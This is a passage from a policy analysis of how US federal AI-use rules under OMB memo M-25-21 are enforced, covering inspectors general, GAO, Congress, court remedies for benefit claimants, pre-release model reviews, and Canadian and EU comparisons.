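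Agencies also had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with M-25-21. FedScoop found about 20 plans across 22 agencies, some of which had published only a broader AI strategy. OMB may be pressing agencies in private, but outsiders can't see whether it is. When GAO reviewed federal AI requirements in 2025, OMB officials declined to meet its auditors.

### Inspectors general and GAO

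An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as the agency's head, and has a legal right to the agency's records, so is best placed to request the fraud model's test report. Under FISMA, inspectors general evaluate their agencies' information security every year. M-25-21 does not direct them to do the same for its seven practices, so any such review depends on each inspector general's priorities. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in January 2025 that the department had taken steps to govern AI but needed to do more to ensure its appropriate use.

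An inspector general can recommend shutting a system down but cannot order a shutdown. Inspectors general are also less independent than they were. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

GAO is further removed from the agencies because it works for Congress. Its record shows that recommendations alone can achieve little. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In ten of them, GAO asked an agency to plan how it would bring each AI application into line with a 2020 executive order or retire it, which is close to the duty to discontinue in M-25-21. All ten were open in mid-2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July 2025,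 none of which concerned retiring AI. These were apparently the same four that GAO had closed a year earlier.

GAO also needs records to audit agencies, and agencies have recently refused to provide them. GAO examined whether six agencies had protected their systems when they gave access to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. After 18 months, four agencies had provided incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs had not engaged (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the data were safe (GAO, 2026, *DOGE*). That audit was not about AI,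 but an AI audit would depend on the same right to records, and Veterans Affairs runs almost half of the government's declared high-impact AI.

Even a completed audit may cover less than the public wants to know. In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) accused the department of failing to meet even minimal transparency standards. Both can be right, because an entry can have every required field and still contain almost nothing about how well an enforcement tool performs. GAO's finding also came before the April deadline for the minimum practices.

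### Congress

Congress has the most power to change the benefits agency's incentives. It could write the seven practices into a statute, or forbid agencies to spend money on untested high-impact AI. A spending ban would have real consequences, because officials who knowingly and willfully spend money that Congress has not made available can be prosecuted under the Antideficiency Act. Congress already requires the inventory by law, and it requires notice when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon. It has not passed a similar law on testing or appeals for civilian AI.

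For this reason, GAO used its October 2026 report on the Pentagon, *Artificial Intelligence*, to ask Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February and does not have to list any of them in the public inventory.

Individual members of Congress can hold "shadow hearings" outside the committee system to publicize testimony, but they can't subpoena an agency's test reports. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) describes one on immigration enforcement technology that Representatives Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson held on 15 July.

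### What a court would do for the claimant

A claimant who lost income because of the untested model could not simply sue to enforce M-25-21. M-25-21 states in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and courts usually respect such disclaimers in White House instructions to agencies.

*Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) shows how this can affect someone seeking benefits. A Social Security official wrongly told a woman that she was not eligible and did not advise her to file a written application, although the agency's internal manual instructed officials to do so. She lost almost a year of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the manual "has no legal force". A competing line of cases includes *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), which held that agencies must follow their own procedures where people's rights are at stake, even internal ones that are stricter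 than the law would otherwise require. A claimant could cite *Ruiz*, but the footnote in M-25-21 makes courts more likely to follow *Hansen*.

The claimant has better arguments that don't depend on M-25-21. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge a final agency decision as arbitrary, and the agency would struggle to defend stopping someone's income because of a score from an untested model. The missing test would be evidence in that case, though not itself the legal wrong. If the agency stopped payment without notice and a hearing, the claimant could also rely on *Goldberg*. A court could order the agency to reconsider the claim and, in a suitable case, bar it from using the model this way. It could not award damages under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it could order the agency to pay benefits it owed.

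All of this assumes that the claimant knows about the model and can find a lawyer. The official who approved the launch signed the risk acceptance, so the agency could discipline them, but no rule requires it to.

### Early access to the most advanced models

The government has acted much faster against a supplier than it is known to have acted against any of its own agencies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's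 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

That description seems fair. Companies can decline to take part, but they now know that the government is able and willing to pull a model from the market. Few would therefore treat its requests as optional.

Tucker (2026) reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

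There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, attackers could use the report as a guide until the developer fixes the problem. Developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to answer them. Companies may also share less about unreleased products if competitors could read the file.

These reasons apply to test questions and vulnerabilities, but not to who makes the decision, what standard a model has to meet, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal. Unless the government publishes those rules, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce acted in June because of a danger in the models or because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Other governments separate the two kinds of information. In the UK, for example, AISI publishes findings from pre-release tests but leaves out details that would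 help an attacker.

Secrecy also makes the framework less useful to an agency that buys the model later. If the benefits agency can't see what the government's reviewers tested, it has no basis for assuming that their review shows the model is safe to use on claims. A test for cyberattack skills would not detect errors in a claimant's file.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada has had binding rules for government algorithms since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so it applies even when a system's output is only one factor in a decision. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels, and publishes the result. Higher levels require internal or external peer review and a human to make the final decision. The highest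 level also requires approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.

The Treasury Board may respond to a breach with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows and that it considers appropriate. That power is broader than anything in M-25-21, but there appears to be no public record of a penalty for breaching the directive. Some evidence suggests that departments have not always followed it. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had found 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, while the government had published 18 impact assessments. Many of the 303 probably fell outside the directive, so the difference does not show how many breaches there were. But Redden had to assemble the list from news reports, parliamentary documents and information requests, which suggests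 that the government was not checking compliance very closely.

The EU's AI Act goes further by giving enforcement to authorities outside the body that uses the system. These national authorities can demand documents, order corrections and have a system taken out of use. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and notify the authority of the results. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

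The penalties are less certain for governments than for companies. A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large firm) for most breaches of the high-risk rules. Each member state decides whether, and by how much, its own public bodies can be fined. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for using banned AI and €750,000 for other breaches. No authority appears to have fined a public body under the Act. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have been delayed and do not yet cover benefits systems.

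Older European laws provide better evidence of what outside enforcement can do. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to flag possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Officials could still use SyRI at the time, and the government stopped using it after the ruling. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in the childcare benefits system. The power to stop a system matters more to claimants than the power to fine, since this fine came after thousands of families had already suffered and was paid by one part of the state to another.

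### The case for leaving enforcement to agencies

The best argument for M-25-21's approach is that a rigid rule could do harm. Veterans Affairs uses high-impact AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. If an outside inspector had to shut down every tool with an incomplete form, some patients could lose a useful second check. Staff who run the tool know better than an auditor whether a gap in the paperwork is dangerous and how to switch the tool off without disrupting care.

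Penalties could make agencies less honest. Some already removed high-impact labels around a deadline that carried no penalty, and more would probably do so if the label exposed them to fines. Outside inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Brookings found that the government had posted only 160 full-time roles requiring AI skills since the start of 2025, and that just under 3% of its technical job listings since 2016 mentioned those skills.

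These are good reasons to let agencies decide how to meet a requirement and how to wind a system down, but much weaker reasons to let an agency be the only judge of whether it has met the requirement. An agency can know about a problem and carry on, as Australia's did with Robodebt after its lawyers had raised doubts. Agencies also had this flexibility under the April deadline, and the EPA still had a deployed system that fell short by its own account.

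A modest outside check would avoid most of the costs. Each year, inspectors general could pick 45 of the 445 high-impact uses at random and ask for the test report, its date and the name of whoever accepted the risk. If agencies had wrongly claimed to have tested 10% of these uses, the sample would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors would need little AI expertise to discover that a report doesn't exist. They should also sample uses that agencies have ruled out of the high-impact category, so that agencies can't escape the check by relabeling a system.

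Congress could protect claimants without a fine by barring the benefits agency from suspending payments on the model's flags if it could not produce a test report within 30 days. The bar would last until the agency produced the report. Investigators could still use the flags to choose which claims to examine, and a medical tool could stay in use under closer supervision. At 131 flags a working day, about 2,000 honest people would still lose their payments during those 30 days, so there is a strong case for requiring the report before launch.
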